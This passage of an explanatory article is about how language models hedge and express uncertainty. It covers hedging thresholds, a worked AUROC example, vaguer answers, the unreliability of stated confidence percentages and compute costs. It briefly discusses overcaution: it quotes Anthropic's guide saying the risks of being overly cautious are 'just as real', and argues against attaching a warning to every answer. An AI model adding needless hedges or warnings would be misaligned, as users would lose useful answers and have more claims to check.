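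In its guide, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and warns against excessive caution. In *Claude's Constitution*, hugobowne quotes the guide's statement that the risks of being unhelpful or overly cautious are "just as real" as those of being harmful or dishonest. Attaching a warning to every answer, regardless of doubt, would fit poorly with both pieces of guidance.

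OpenAI's ranking doesn't measure how much hedging improves a wrong answer relative to how much it worsens a right one, so a developer has to choose how unsure a model should be before it hedges. The right threshold for a drug dose is unlikely to be right for a film title.

### What the repairs cost

If a model is usually right, even a good signal will put most hedges on true claims. Suppose a model makes 200 claims, 10 of them false, and hedges 8 of the false ones and 19 of the 190 true ones. Its hedges have an AUROC of 0.85, better than Cacioli's rescued model achieved, yet 19 of the 27 hedged claims, about 70%, are true. This need not be a fault, because "probably" describes those claims well and a reader can find 8 of the 10 errors by checking 27 claims instead of 200. Hedging becomes needless when the model also hedges claims it has no particular reason to doubt, because the reader then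 has more to check for each error found.

A vaguer answer avoids some of this checking but discards the model's best guess. "In the sixteenth century" is enough for a tourist, but a historian would rather have "probably 1586" and look it up. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two approaches, so that the answer gives only as much detail as the model can support and a hedge shows how confident the model is in that detail.

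Percentages can suggest more precision than they have. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence in the same answer by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold only because of the wording. Hedges don't suggest such precision, but readers have to guess how much confidence they express. Tao and colleagues note that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70% confidence. The experiment with shaded words suggests that marking the wrong words can also do harm, since the shading made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

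The amount of computing needed depends on when the sampling happens. Eikema and colleagues used a single graphics processor for 15 hours to generate data for both kinds of hedge, and for about 2.5 hours to train each model. After training, the model generates each answer only once. Steering needs access to a model's activations, and Miao and Ungar's version also needs a separate run for the confidence rating. Checking a long answer by sampling takes much more computing, since comparing 20 claims with ten other answers takes 200 comparisons. Asking a model to hedge takes almost none by comparison. The instruction alone did little for GPT-5, but Tao and colleagues found that its hedges improved substantially when it could reason first, which used roughly 1,000 extra tokens per question.
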